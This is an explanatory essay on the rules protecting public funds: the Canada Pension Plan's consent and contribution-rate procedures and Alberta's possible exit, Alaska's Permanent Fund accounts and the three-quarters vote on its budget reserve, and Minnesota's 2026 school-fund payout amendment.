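Contribution rates have a separate procedure. Every three years, the federal and provincial finance ministers review the plan's finances, using a report by the Chief Actuary, a federal official. For the base plan (the plan before its 2016 expansion), the report includes the lowest steady contribution rate that would keep the plan sustainable. Under section 113.1, the federal cabinet can set new rates by regulation if the finance minister recommends them after the review. The regulation needs the consent of two-thirds of the included provinces, which must together have two-thirds of the population of all included provinces. It can raise the employee's rate by at most 0.1 percentage points a year.

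If the current rate is below the actuary's minimum and the ministers recommend nothing, the default applies, and rates and benefits change by formula. Section 114 exempts these changes from both provincial consent and the wait until the third year. The International Social Security Association's *Guideline 60. Changes in contribution rates and benefit entitlements* describes the default provisions as "self-sustaining".

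Suppose employees and employers each pay 4.95 per cent into the base plan, and the actuary finds that each should pay 5.25 per cent. Under the formula, contributors cover half of the 0.30-point gap over three years, so each side's rate rises to 5.00 per cent, then 5.05 and then 5.10. Pensioners help to cover the rest by losing their yearly inflation increases for three years. A pension of $1,000 a month would still be $1,000 at the end, but if prices rose by 2 per cent a year it would buy nearly 6 per cent less. If half the gap were no more than 0.1 points, the rate would rise at once. If the actuary's minimum were no higher than 4.95 per cent, contributors would cover any gap in full and pensioners would keep their increases.

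So a deadlock costs workers, employers and pensioners money, and all three can complain to their governments. Ministers therefore have a reason to agree on something better, which they would lack if a deadlock left the old rates in place. The provinces have also accepted the automatic change in advance. For benefits added by the 2016 expansion, the federal cabinet sets the details of the formula by regulation, and the provinces must consent to that regulation before anyone knows which way it will move the rates.

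The ministers can still override the default formula by recommending that rates not rise, even if the actuary has found the rate too low. The finance minister must publish that recommendation in the official gazette in time for the override to take effect. Section 113.1 sets no threshold for this recommendation. The default therefore protects against deadlock among the ministers but does little to stop them from agreeing to ignore the actuary.

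The default also repairs the plan's finances without addressing what caused the shortfall. If the investment board lost a fifth of the fund, the actuary might find the contribution rate too low, and workers and pensioners would start to pay for the loss. The same manager could keep investing under the same mandate until someone used another procedure to change the manager or the mandate.

### How long changes have taken

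The largest reform so far created the investment board. Wrobel and Domingue (1997) explain in *Bill C-2*, a summary for members of Parliament, that the fund held about $39 billion, roughly two years of benefits, and that the plan had to draw $1.2 billion from it in 1996. The Chief Actuary expected the fund to run out by 2015. Without reform, the combined contribution rate would have had to rise from 5.85 per cent of covered earnings to 14.2 per cent by 2030. The bill raised the rate faster, to 9.9 per cent by 2003, and was meant to hold it there. It also trimmed some benefits and gave new money to the board to invest at arm's length from governments.

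The provinces had a stake in the old arrangement because the fund had lent them money at the federal government's borrowing rate, which is usually lower than a province could get for itself. Parliament was therefore asking them to approve the end of their own cheap loans. They kept limited borrowing rights at market rates, and the Investment Board Act still requires the board to replace a province's pre-1998 bonds with new twenty-year bonds when they mature, if the province asks. These terms may have helped secure the provinces' consent.

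British Columbia and Saskatchewan did not join the agreement, but the other eight provinces had about five-sixths of the population. The reform would have failed if the rules had required unanimity. Under the two-thirds rule, it would still have failed if Ontario or any two more provinces had objected.

The first draft of the legislation lapsed because of an election in April 1997. The government tabled a new bill on 25 September, and it became law on 18 December. The new contribution rules took effect on 1 January 1998 and the investment board's Act on 1 April, about two years after the withdrawals of 1996 and less than four months after Parliament's final vote. The second interval is a little misleading because the governments had negotiated their agreement before the bill reached Parliament. Two years was tolerable for a fund that the actuary expected to last until 2015.

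Parliament backdated the higher contribution rate to 1 January 1997. Under the current third-year rule, a notice given in 1997 would have delayed the increase until 2000. Parliament must have avoided the waiting period, probably by overriding it in the new Act. That was a sensible exception for an urgent fix that most governments supported, and it suggests that the waiting period restrains Parliament less than the need for consent does.

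The 2016 expansion took longer, and no emergency was driving it. Ontario had campaigned for higher pensions since the late 2000s, as workplace pension schemes weakened. Parliament passed the expansion in December 2016. The new contribution rates entered the statute less than three months later, based on a comparison of the Government of Canada's earlier version of section 113.1 with the version dated 3 March 2017. Workers first paid them in January 2019, about a decade after Ontario's campaign began. That was the earliest date the third-year rule allows for a notice given in 2016.

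The expansion also had to cover its own cost, as section 113.1 directs ministers to consider that any increase in benefits must come with a permanent increase in contributions to fund it. Without this provision, current voters in every province might agree to raise their own pensions at their grandchildren's expense, and a consent rule would not stop them.

Minor changes can take as long as major ones. The 2009 amendments to the Investment Board Act, which Butler described as housekeeping, removed the obsolete clause on foreign property and settled the order of approvals for regulations. The Government of Canada's version of section 53 with the new wording dates from 31 December 2011, about two years after Parliament passed it. Either the provinces or the federal cabinet may have been slow, since neither had much reason to hurry.

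The provinces took even longer to approve a benefit for parents. According to the Canadian Museum of History's *Reaching More Canadians*, governments introduced it in 1978 so that parents would not lose pension for years spent at home with young children. It took effect only when the provinces ratified it in 1983, and governments then applied it retroactively to 1978.

Backdating made that delay less harmful, because a government can work out what a parent should have received and pay the difference. It can do much less about a delay in changing how the fund invests. If governments had agreed in 1983 to replace a manager who began losing money in 1978, they couldn't have undone the trades made in those five years.

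### Leaving the plan

A province that cannot get the changes it wants can leave the plan without the other provinces' consent. Under section 3 of the plan's statute, the province gives written notice that it will set up a comparable plan and take over the pensions its workers have already earned. If it gives notice in 2026, its legislature has until about the start of 2028 to pass the law creating the new plan. The federal cabinet must then recognize that plan, which begins on 1 January 2029.

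The departing province takes a share of the fund. Under section 113, that share is the province's contributions plus the investment return "derived from" them, minus the benefits already paid and a share of the running costs. In 2023 the Alberta government claimed that this formula entitled it to 53 per cent of the fund, or about $334 billion. Alberta has about 15 per cent of the population of the nine contributing provinces.

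The amount a departing province receives depends on what "derived from" means. Suppose two provinces contribute $100 million each on the same day. The plan immediately pays out $20 million to pensioners in the younger province and $80 million to pensioners in the older one, and the remaining $100 million doubles. If the provinces split the $100 million return in proportion to their contributions, the younger one leaves with 100 + 50 − 20, or $130 million. If each province earns a return only on the money it left in the fund, the younger one's $80 million doubles and it leaves with $160 million. Alberta has a young population with high earnings, so it gains from the second reading. This vagueness is a serious weakness in an exit rule, because a province has to decide whether to leave before it knows what it will get.

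Federal and provincial officials asked the Chief Actuary, Assia Billig, for her own position on the formula. She announced the resulting report in December 2024 in *Statement from the Chief Actuary* (Billig, 2024). The dispute over the amount continued. A provincial panel called for a referendum on leaving in December 2025, according to a headline in the International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans' *Pension News (Canada)*. Premier Danielle Smith nevertheless kept the question off the ballot in Alberta's 19 October 2026 referendum, which covered other subjects. She told the Western Standard afterwards that the proposal would have failed, and that it is very hard to bring a proposal back once voters have rejected it. She still wanted a figure from the federal government, which she thought might change some minds.

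So Albertans' own doubts, rather than the other provinces, have kept Alberta in the Canada Pension Plan so far. Heather McPherson, a member of Parliament from Edmonton, proposed giving the other provinces a formal say. Her Bill C-207, introduced in June 2025, would let a province leave only if two-thirds of the provinces without their own plan agreed, according to openparliament.ca's *An Act to amend the Canada Pension Plan* (2025). She argued that Alberta's departure could harm millions of contributors elsewhere. Private members' bills rarely become law, and at its introduction hers had not yet won the draw that decides which of them the House can debate.

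The bill's summary mentions no population test. If there is none, six of nine provinces could approve an exit over Ontario's objection. Four could refuse it, which would keep Alberta in a plan where Ontario alone can block changes to the terms. The argument for the bill is that an exit moves money and risk onto people who have no vote on it. The argument against it is that the right to leave is the only protection an outvoted province can use without allies. If seven provinces and the federal government agreed to raid the fund, a province in the minority could take its workers' share elsewhere, but it would have to wait more than two years.

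Parliament also probably could not stop a province from running its own plan, because the Constitution Act, 1867 lets Parliament legislate on old-age pensions but gives provincial pension laws priority over federal ones. A consent rule might keep the province's share of the money in the federal fund, which could be enough to make leaving unattractive.

If Alberta left the plan, Ontario's share of the population that counts for investment regulations would rise from half to nearly 60 per cent. Alberta might also keep a vote under section 114, as Quebec has, if it signed the same kind of agreement about federal employees. It could then help block changes to the plan.

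### Whether Parliament could repeal section 114

Section 114 is not one of the six items it protects. Parliament has amended it several times since 1985, as it would any other part of a statute. Canada appears to have made the same mistake as California did with its school bonds, leaving the threshold easier to change than the things it protects. A federal government with a simple majority could repeal section 114 and, once the repeal was in force, rewrite the investment board's mandate without asking any province.

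The closest precedent is the Supreme Court of Canada's 1991 opinion in *Reference re Canada Assistance Plan*. Under that plan, the federal government paid about half the cost of provincial welfare programmes. Its agreements with the provinces allowed changes by mutual consent, or termination on a year's notice. In 1990, to save money, the federal government introduced a bill capping the growth of its payments to Ontario, Alberta and British Columbia at 5 per cent a year, without those provinces' consent. British Columbia argued that it could legitimately expect to be asked for its consent. The court unanimously rejected this argument, holding that a government's past promises do not stop it from introducing a bill and that Parliament remains free to change an ordinary statute.

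Section 114 is stronger than the provision in that case in one respect, because it governs when an Act of Parliament takes effect, whereas the Assistance Plan's consent rule governed the amendment of agreements. Provincial lawyers could therefore call section 114 a "manner and form" requirement, a rule about how laws are made that courts sometimes enforce against the legislature that adopted it. They could also argue that a repeal followed by a new mandate alters the Investment Board Act "indirectly" and so needs consent from the start.

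The 1991 opinion makes both arguments difficult. The court noted that federal law presumes Parliament can repeal or amend any Act, and it would expect very clear words before reading an ordinary statute as an exception. Section 114 has clear words about benefits, rates and the board, but none about its own repeal. A court would probably uphold an explicit repeal of the section. It might well be less generous to a government that left section 114 in place and ignored it, because the section would still apply to the new Act.

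No federal government has tried to repeal section 114, probably for political more than legal reasons. Members of Parliament who voted for the repeal would have to defend it to voters in the provinces that lost their say. Those provinces could also respond by giving notice that they were leaving, and under section 113 each would take its share of the fund.

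## Alaska and Minnesota: capital protected by the constitution

Canada's consent rule is in an ordinary statute, which Parliament could probably repeal. Alaska put the main protection for the Alaska Permanent Fund in the state constitution, which the legislature cannot change without voter approval, and nobody has amended the clause since 1976. The clause has stopped the legislature from spending the fund's principal, but it has also helped preserve a flaw that the trustees have wanted to fix since 2000. Minnesota's constitution had a similar flaw in its rules for a school fund, which voters corrected in November 2026.

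### What section 15 locks

Article IX, section 15 of Alaska's constitution requires the state to put at least 25 per cent of certain mineral revenues into the Alaska Permanent Fund and to use the principal only for income-producing investments. These revenues are lease rentals, royalties, the proceeds of royalty sales, the state's share of federal mineral revenue, and bonuses, which companies pay up front for a lease. They do not include taxes on oil production. The fund's income goes to the state's general fund unless a law provides otherwise.

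Alaska had to amend its constitution to create the Permanent Fund. The original constitution barred the legislature from dedicating revenue to a special purpose, because the drafters wanted legislators and the governor to set priorities every year. Governor Jay Hammond proposed an exception so that later generations would share in the oil money and the state would waste less of it. More than two-thirds of voters approved the amendment, according to Rietveld's *A Rules-Based Permanent-Endowment Model for Alaska* (2024), a paper the fund's trustees commissioned from a specialist in state-owned funds.

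Amending section 15 requires the votes of 27 of the 40 representatives and 14 of the 20 senators, and then the voters' approval. Seven senators can therefore stop an amendment that every other legislator supports. The governor has no formal role.

The legislature may also call a constitutional convention at any time, though no one has used this route against the fund. The constitution sets no supermajority for the call, and a convention can propose any change, subject to ratification by the people. A simple majority of legislators could therefore begin the process of removing the principal's protection. But the convention could also propose changes to the rest of the constitution, which would probably deter many legislators from calling one.

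Part of the saving depends on ordinary law. A statute raises the fund's share to 50 per cent of royalties on leases issued after 1980. *The Role of Sovereign Wealth Funds in Saving, Stabilization, and Generating Income* (Rietveld, 2020), an earlier paper for the trustees, reports that the legislature failed to pay in $199 million of this money for fiscal years 2018 and 2019 (July 2017 to June 2019). Inflation leaves a larger gap, because section 15 protects the principal's dollar amount but not its purchasing power. It took about $50 billion in 2023 to buy what $10 billion bought in 1977. A statute calls for a yearly transfer into the principal, known as inflation-proofing, but the legislature can skip it.

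### Two accounts in one portfolio

Since the early 1980s a statute has divided the fund into two accounts. The principal holds the mineral revenue and anything the legislature adds to it. The earnings reserve receives interest, dividends, rents and profits from selling investments. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, the state body that manages the money, invests both accounts as a single portfolio, so the division exists only in the accounting records.

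If an investment rises in value and the fund keeps it, the two accounts share the gain in proportion to their size. Suppose the corporation paid $100 million for shares that are now worth $150 million. On the balances of February 2025, the principal would receive about $44 million of the gain and the reserve $6 million. If the corporation then sold the shares, the whole $50 million would go to the reserve, where the legislature could spend it. A manager can therefore remove money from constitutional protection through an ordinary sale, without any vote.

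The legislature takes money from the reserve mainly for the state budget and for inflation-proofing. Since fiscal year 2019 it has taken a yearly draw for the budget, which pays for public services and for the dividend, a cash payment to every eligible resident. The draw is now 5 per cent of the fund's average value over the first five of the last six fiscal years. Each use requires a simple majority in each house and the governor's consent. The 5 per cent limit is set only by statute, so the legislature could take more with the same approval.

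At the end of February 2025 the fund was worth $81.3 billion, with $71.5 billion in the principal and $9.8 billion in the reserve, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *The Alaska Permanent Fund Evolution to a Single-Fund Endowment* (2025). The state had committed $3.8 billion of the reserve to the next draw and $1.0 billion to inflation-proofing. Another $1.8 billion was gains on unsold investments, which left $3.2 billion to spend. The corporation counted only $58.7 billion, or 72 per cent of the fund, as constitutionally protected. It left out $12.8 billion of gains on unsold investments in the principal, presumably because selling those investments would turn the gains into spendable earnings.

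### The dividend is outside the lock

Alaska's constitution does not guarantee the dividend, although many Alaskans think of it as the fund's purpose. In 2016, after a fall in oil prices, the legislature appropriated an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends under a formula more than thirty years old. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it, and each eligible resident received $1,022. The legislature did not override the veto, which would have required the votes of three-quarters of its members, or 45 of 60.

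State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the words "unless otherwise provided by law" in section 15 allowed the legislature to commit the fund's income to dividends permanently, with no possibility of a veto. The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* in 2017. It held that those words let the legislature choose where to deposit the income, as it did when it created the earnings reserve, but that spending the income still requires an appropriation, which the governor can veto. The court reasoned that if voters in 1976 had been asked to change the budget process so drastically, there would surely have been some public discussion of the change, but it found none. It also confirmed that nobody can spend the principal without another amendment.

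An Alaskan government can cut the dividend by ordinary means or pay one large enough to empty the reserve. Walker ran for governor again in 2026 and proposed ending the dividend with a one-time payment of $10,000 to each eligible resident. KTOO, a public broadcaster in Juneau, put the cost at about $6.2 billion, based on 618,000 applicants. That was roughly what the reserve would hold after the draws and inflation-proofing transfers for that year and the next. Walker's running mate, Randy Hoffbeck, said they had calculated the $10,000 from the reserve's balance.

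The whole fund was then worth $89 billion, so Walker could have paid out about 7 per cent of it, on top of the regular draws, with the votes of 21 representatives and 11 senators. It is debatable whether this would have been capture or correction. Hoffbeck argued that ending the dividend would free about $1 billion for the budget from 2028, while Tom Begich, a rival candidate, called the plan fiscally irresponsible. Section 15 would have protected the principal either way, but the next draws would have depended on what the fund earned in the meantime.

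### How the reserve could run out

The reserve could also run out without anyone raiding it. In 1980 the fund held only bonds and similar investments, which earn mostly interest, so it was easy to separate income from capital. As interest rates fell over the following decades, the corporation moved most of the money into shares, property and private companies. Much of the return on these is a rise in price, which the legislature cannot spend until the fund sells them. The draw depends on the value of the whole fund, but the money can come only from the reserve. McGann warned about this kind of drift, in which the wording of an entrenched rule stays the same while its effect changes.

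The legislature made the reserve more fragile while trying to protect the principal. It skipped inflation-proofing in five fiscal years between 2016 and 2022 and fell about $4.4 billion behind. It made special transfers of $4 billion in each of fiscal years 2020 and 2022, partly to catch up, and a record inflation-proofing transfer of $4.18 billion in 2023. Over four years, it moved almost $13 billion from the reserve to the principal. By June 2023 the reserve had fallen to $10.5 billion, half its level two years earlier and less than three times the next draw.

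The legislature can add money to the principal by a simple majority, but withdrawing it requires a two-thirds vote of each house and voter approval. A legislature that transfers too much therefore cannot easily reverse the transfer. More recent transfers have been smaller, at $1.4 billion for fiscal year 2024 and $1.0 billion for 2025.

In a 2020 paper, Rietveld warned that several poor years could leave the reserve short, but gave no probability. The 2024 paper reports three sets of simulations.

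| Simulation | Reserve at the start | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | $21.2 billion | Slightly lower returns than in the next run | Less than a 5% chance of running out within ten years |
| Starting July 2023 | $10.5 billion | Median return of 7.2% and inflation of 2.5%; the draw comes before inflation-proofing; no catch-up transfers | 5.4% chance of running out by fiscal year 2026; 20% chance of doing so at least once in ten years |
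| Addendum of February 2024 | $10.5 billion | Same median return and inflation; the state can also spend the first three-quarters of each year's earnings | More than a 5% chance of no payment by 2028 and more than 10% by 2033 |

Rietveld says the rise from under 5 per cent to 20 per cent is due to the smaller starting balance. In the addendum, the fund's consultant, Callan, uses a more generous assumption about what the state may spend, and notes that a stricter one would make the shortfalls earlier and worse.

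The reserve could run short even in good markets. In one of Rietveld's projections, the fund earns 7.45 per cent every year, close to its long-term average, and is worth $87 billion by the end of fiscal year 2027. The reserve then holds only $3.0 billion, less than the following year's draw of $4.0 billion. When he tested the 2023 balances against eleven twenty-year periods of market history since 1900, the reserve fell short in seven. A repeat of the returns from 2000 to 2019 would produce shortfalls in eight of the twenty years, totalling $11.4 billion.

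Actual results have been better so far. Rising markets helped bring the fund to $89 billion, and the reserve still had a useful balance in 2026, according to KTOO's figures. But it had earlier fallen short of the state's commitments. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, at the start of fiscal year 2019 the reserve had $12.9 billion in realised earnings beyond what the state had committed. By the start of fiscal year 2025, it was $0.4 billion short.

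The corporation could refill the reserve by selling investments to realise their gains, but Rietveld considers this a last resort. In the simulations, selling all the publicly traded shares and bonds every year raises the reserve's income in the first year but has almost no effect by the fourth, because the old gains have already been realised. In a bad market, the reserve then has no stored gains to absorb its losses. The trading would also reduce the annual return on those assets by about a quarter of a percentage point. Selling to maintain the draw also shrinks the principal that the constitution protects, because the extra income comes from gains that the books had credited to it.

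### The proposed repair

The Alaska Permanent Fund's trustees want to merge its two accounts and let the legislature draw up to 5 per cent of the whole fund each year. They passed resolutions supporting such a change in 2000, 2003, 2004 and 2020. A merger would make the draw reliable and raise the constitutionally protected share of the fund from 72 to 95 per cent, on the February 2025 figures. Several legislatures debated such amendments in the early 2000s and again between 2019 and 2022, but none had reached the voters by the time of Rietveld's 2024 paper.

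The Alaska Legislature's *Senate Joint Resolution No. 14* (2025), or SJR 14, proposed little beyond this repair. The Senate Finance Committee introduced it in March 2025, for voters to decide at the 2026 election. It would have kept all income in the fund and capped the draw at 5 per cent of the fund's average value over the same five years used in the existing statute. The legislature could also have appropriated money for the fund's management costs. On 30 June 2027 the reserve would have become part of the principal. SJR 14 did not mention dividends, so the legislature would have continued to decide how to divide the draw.

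Because 5 per cent was a maximum, a simple majority could have taken less in any year, but taking more would have required another amendment. This seems sensible for a fund whose future owners cannot vote. It is less clear that 5 per cent was the right limit. Callan expected the fund to earn about 4.7 per cent a year above inflation. Since the draw uses an average of past values, it would usually be slightly less than 5 per cent of the current value. Even so, Callan put the chance that returns would cover both the draw and inflation over ten years at only about 51 per cent. A single account would inflation-proof the fund only if returns were high enough, although the trustees say it would do so automatically.

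Combining the two accounts would also leave later Alaskans with a smaller fund if returns were poor. At the 5th percentile of Callan's simulations, a single account gives the state $33.8 billion over ten years, compared with $21.6 billion from two, but leaves the fund worth $51.8 billion in 2033 instead of $61.4 billion. Under the two-account system, an empty reserve would cause a budget crisis, but it would also stop the state from spending the principal in a bad market, which some people might see as the purpose of the constitutional protection.

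Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed his own amendment in January 2026. KTOO's *Dunleavy introduces sales tax, new dividend formula and other pieces of fiscal* reports that it would have merged the accounts and capped the draw at 5 per cent, much as the trustees wanted. It would also have written a new dividend formula into the constitution, splitting each draw equally between dividends and state services. In the next budget, dividends would have cost about $2 billion, or $3,200 for each eligible resident. The larger plan also included a temporary sales tax, a spending limit and periodic votes on whether to continue government programmes. The tax bill would have taken effect only if the amendment and the other main bills passed too.

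Dunleavy's successor takes office on 7 December 2026. By October the contest was between the Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, who led the polls, and three Republicans. In KYUK's *Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins pitches himself as a changemaker in Alaska governor’s race*, he promises to refill the state's savings accounts and dismisses the idea of a $4,000 dividend without new taxes as magical thinking. His main revenue proposals in the article are two changes to corporate tax, and it describes no plan of his to merge the fund's accounts. A new governor might feel little pressure to act, since the war with Iran had raised oil prices and analysts expected a surplus of nearly $1 billion.

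### What the two-thirds rule blocked, and what the dividend blocked

The two-thirds rule blocks one part of the repair. Under the present constitution, a simple majority could move the entire reserve into the principal, but it could not then draw 5 per cent of the combined account, because the draw would come from protected money.

The trustees have suggested that the legislature merge the accounts by statute instead of seeking an amendment. Their theory is that section 15 protects the principal's original purchasing power rather than the exact dollars in it. "Income" would then mean the fund's long-term return above inflation. Rietveld points out that the legislature already defines income by statute and that modern trust law treats income similarly. But the Alaska Supreme Court relied on the plain meaning of section 15 in 2017 and refused to add terms that the voters had not approved. If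 the court accepted the theory, a later majority could try to define income more generously, and the principal would lose some of its protection from being spent.

The threshold does not explain why smaller changes failed. In 2020 Rietveld suggested keeping at least two or three times the latest draw in the reserve, which the legislature could have required by simple majority. In 2024 he was still recommending a minimum, now four times the draw, with a pause in inflation-proofing whenever the balance approached it. For much of the time between the two papers, legislators had been moving money out of the reserve.

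Dunleavy's plan would probably have failed even under a simple majority, because leaders on both sides doubted it. Lawmakers rejected it out of hand, according to KYUK. The objections KTOO reported were about taxes, spending and the dividend, not the merger. House Speaker Bryce Edgmon, an independent, thought the plan as a whole would make the state's budget problem worse. DeLena Johnson, who led the Republican minority in the House, called it incomplete. Neil Steininger, a former budget director for Dunleavy, warned that committing half of the steady investment income to dividends would leave public services more dependent on the price of oil.

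The two obstacles can also reinforce each other. Suppose, for illustration, that twelve of Alaska's twenty senators would vote for a merger alone. The other eight would accept it only with a guaranteed dividend, perhaps because a merger would end their chance of paying larger dividends from the reserve. Seven of the twelve would vote against any such guarantee. The merger alone then gets twelve votes, and the merger with a guarantee gets thirteen. Either version would pass if eleven votes were enough, but neither reaches the required fourteen, even though all twenty senators would accept some form of the merger. A high threshold gives each side of an unrelated dispute more power to block the merger.

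Repealing the threshold would not be a good answer, because the majority that could then merge the accounts could also spend the principal. Alaska could instead separate the merger from the division of the draw, as SJR 14 did, and leave that division to the yearly budget. That would still require supporters of a large dividend to give up the reserve without a guarantee in return.

### Minnesota changes its payout rule

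Minnesota's Permanent School Fund had the same flaw but stricter limits on spending. The state constitution protected the principal and limited payments to schools to interest and dividends. Profit from selling investments stayed in the fund, whereas in Alaska it counts as spendable income. Payments came to about 2.5 per cent of the fund's value a year. On 3 November 2026 voters approved an annual payout of 4.5 per cent.

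The old rule also gave a manager who wanted to help schools immediately a reason to buy bonds and high-dividend shares, even if other investments would earn more in total. Under a percentage rule, the payout doesn't depend on whether returns come from interest or rising prices, so the manager can aim for the best overall return. The fund also needs no separate reserve that could run out.

Minnesota's legislature can propose a constitutional amendment by a simple majority of each chamber, which means 68 of 134 representatives and 34 of 67 senators. Alaska's two-thirds rule, applied to the same chambers, would require 90 and 45. Minnesota is stricter at the popular vote, because an amendment needs a majority of everyone who votes in the election. A voter who leaves the question blank in effect votes no, whereas in Alaska blank ballots do not count. If 5 per cent of Minnesota voters leave the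 question blank, the amendment needs about 52.6 per cent of those who answer.

The lower legislative threshold may have helped, since Minnesota's sponsors needed 22 fewer representatives and 11 fewer senators than they would have under Alaska's rule. But what the change did probably mattered at least as much. It gave schools more money without a new tax, and no resident stood to lose a yearly cheque, so nobody had to settle a dispute like Alaska's over dividends first. The proposal might have passed under a two-thirds rule too.

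The popularity of Minnesota's new 4.5 per cent payout rate is weak evidence that it is prudent, because a payout that was too high would also please today's voters. Rietveld considers 4 to 5 per cent sustainable for a fund with large holdings of shares and other growth assets, so Minnesota's rate is reasonable if the fund invests that way, but it would be too high for a fund that held mostly bonds. A constitutional limit does not always keep payouts within that range. In 2003 New Mexico's voters narrowly agreed to raise the payout from the state's largest permanent fund from 4.7 to 5.8 per cent, and the rate did not come down to 5 per cent until after 2016.

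## Supermajority votes to spend from a fund

Alaska also has a savings account, the Constitutional Budget Reserve. The legislature can spend any or all of it, but usually needs a three-quarters vote in each house, more than the two-thirds needed to propose a constitutional amendment. The reserve still lost about nine-tenths of its value in the seven years after June 2014.

### Two ways into the reserve

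Voters created the reserve in November 1990 by about two to one. When the state wins or settles a dispute over oil or other mineral revenue, the money goes into the reserve, except for the Permanent Fund's share. Legislators expected several large tax settlements in the 1990s and wanted to keep that money out of the ordinary budget and use it when oil prices fell.

Under Section 17 of the state constitution (Justia, *Article 9*), the legislature can take money out of the reserve in two ways. If the state has less available for a fiscal year than the legislature appropriated for the year before, a simple majority can draw up to the difference. For example, if the legislature appropriated $5 billion last year and has $4 billion available this year, 21 representatives and 11 senators can take up to $1 billion. A larger draw, or any draw in a year without a shortfall, needs 30 of the 40 representatives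 and 15 of the 20 senators, so 11 representatives or 6 senators can block it.

The drafters foresaw that a legislature could inflate the previous year's total by voting extra money late in that year, and then draw more from the reserve. They therefore limited the simple-majority draw to the amount appropriated in the calendar year in which the previous fiscal year began.

Spending from the reserve takes a larger majority than the two-thirds of each house needed to put an amendment before the voters. A coalition too small to spend the reserve could therefore ask voters to lower the threshold.

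### How a court narrowed the easier way

Whether there is a shortfall depends on what counts as "available". In 1994 the legislature passed a statute that counted little more than current revenue and some balances carried forward. Under this narrow definition, the state would appear short of money more often, so a simple majority could use the reserve more often. Former governor Steve Cowper challenged the statute, arguing that all the cash a simple majority could draw on should count, including the balances of state loan programmes.

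The Alaska Supreme Court's *Hickel et al v. Cowper* (1994) rejected both definitions. Cowper's would have required the state to empty its loan programmes before a simple majority could spend from the reserve, which made little sense for a fund intended to keep spending steady. The statute's left out money that the legislature could plainly appropriate. The court held that money is available if the legislature can appropriate it and nobody can spend it until the legislature does. Any other money counts once the legislature appropriates it for the year. An oil-spill fund therefore did not count until it was appropriated, because an official could spend it without a further vote. The Permanent Fund's earnings reserve did count, and it held $1.087 billion beyond its existing commitments.

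That decision prevented a simple majority from spending from the fund in most years. If the state in the example above also has $8 billion in the earnings reserve, it has $12 billion available against last year's $5 billion, and no shortfall. By 2015 the earnings reserve held nearly $8 billion, according to Anchorage Daily News' *State faces multibillion-dollar draw on savings, complex question on spending rules*. Legislators were afraid to spend it because they expected voters to punish them, but it still counted as available. Oil revenue could therefore collapse without producing a shortfall in the constitutional sense, and the three-quarters rule applied in the kind of year for which the drafters had provided the simple-majority rule.

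### The yearly sweep

The state must repay what it takes from the reserve. Until it does, any money still available in the general fund at the end of each fiscal year goes into the reserve, a transfer Alaskans call the sweep. The sweep also empties accounts that the legislature has set aside for a particular purpose, if they are part of the general fund and spending from them requires another appropriation.

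The legislature can return the money immediately by a three-quarters vote, known as the reverse sweep. A successful vote makes the sweep only a bookkeeping entry, but programmes lose their funding if the vote fails. A minority large enough to block the vote can therefore threaten scholarships or electricity subsidies in a dispute about something else.

### The price of votes in 2015

After the price of oil collapsed, Alaska expected a deficit of about $3.2 billion for the fiscal year beginning in July 2015. In April, legislators voted to cover the current year's shortfall by draining a $1.3 billion account that paid for schools in advance, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Legislature's plan balances 2015 budget by draining $1.3 billion education fund* (2015). They needed money from the reserve to cover the following year's deficit. The Senate majority had enough votes to spend from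 it, but the Republican majority in the House was three or four votes short of the required supermajority.

The House Democrats wanted the state to expand Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. According to the Peninsula Clarion's *Legislature adjourns, convenes new session in Anchorage over minority objections*, they also wanted to reverse at least some of about $100 million in cuts. They argued that their proposals, which included a cap on oil tax credits, would save more than the majority's cuts.

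Peninsula Clarion's *House bill would access CBR by putting Permanent Fund earnings off limits* describes a House bill that would have moved $4.9 billion of the Permanent Fund's earnings into the principal in June 2015 and another $1.5 billion a year later. The earnings would no longer have counted as available, so a simple majority, rather than a supermajority, could have used the reserve. The bill would have permanently locked up $6.4 billion so that the majority could avoid bargaining over roughly $100 million.

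The two sides reached a deal in June. It added $30 million to the April spending plan, an increase of less than 1 per cent, according to Governing. The deal included $16 million for schools and smaller sums for ferries, early education and benefits for older people, and it directed the governor to cut $30 million from agency operations to offset pay rises (KTOO, 2015). The Democrats did not get Medicaid expansion, and half of them voted against the budget. But all the Democrats voted for the draw, which the House approved by 38 to 1, according to Alaska Public Media's *House passes operating budget as special session moves toward end* (2015).

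The minority's votes thus cost about 1 per cent of the money they released. The price was low presumably because a refusal would have closed services that Democrats wanted to protect. Securing those votes also delayed the legislature by nearly two months, while state agencies prepared for a partial shutdown.

In 2017, the threat of a shutdown again led legislators to approve spending from savings. The Associated Press (2017) reports that the budget passed the Senate 16 to 1 and the House 31 to 8, one vote more than the House needed.

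### Failed votes and the students' lawsuit

In July 2019 the Alaska House fell one vote short of reversing the sweep. House Republicans were using the vote to seek a larger dividend. The state's budget office expected to remove at least $115 million from the operating budget, according to *By one vote Alaska House again fails to fix capital budget* (Anchorage Daily News, 2019). Payments for college scholarships and rural electricity stopped before the legislature passed the reverse sweep later that month.

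The threshold also delayed emergency money in March 2020, when the House again failed to fully fund the state's coronavirus response, wildfire recovery and Medicaid. In the Anchorage Daily News article *Alaska House again fails to fully fund coronavirus response* (2020), Representative George Rauscher describes the three-quarters vote as his insurance, which he would lose if he gave up his vote. A minority member can therefore refuse to fund something he supports to keep his bargaining power for a later dispute.

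In 2021 the majority tried to put more pressure on opponents by tying construction projects and a larger dividend to the savings vote. Residents would receive $1,100 if the vote succeeded and $525 if it failed. Representative Neal Foster, who helped write the budget, told the Anchorage Daily News (2021) that everyone should feel the effects of a failed vote. The vote failed. The money at risk included $32.7 million for rural electricity, $15.8 million for preventing and responding to spills and $11.8 million for performance scholarships, according to the Alaska Governor's Office's *Budgetary Issues Due to the CBR Vote Failure* (2021).

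The scholarships came from the Higher Education Investment Fund, which the legislature had set up in 2012 with $400 million. Four students sued to keep the fund out of the sweep, arguing that the legislature had already appropriated the money by putting it into the fund. The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Short, et al. v. Alaska Office of Management & Budget* (2022) because paying scholarships from the fund required a second appropriation. The money was therefore available under the 1994 definition, which the court declined to overrule.

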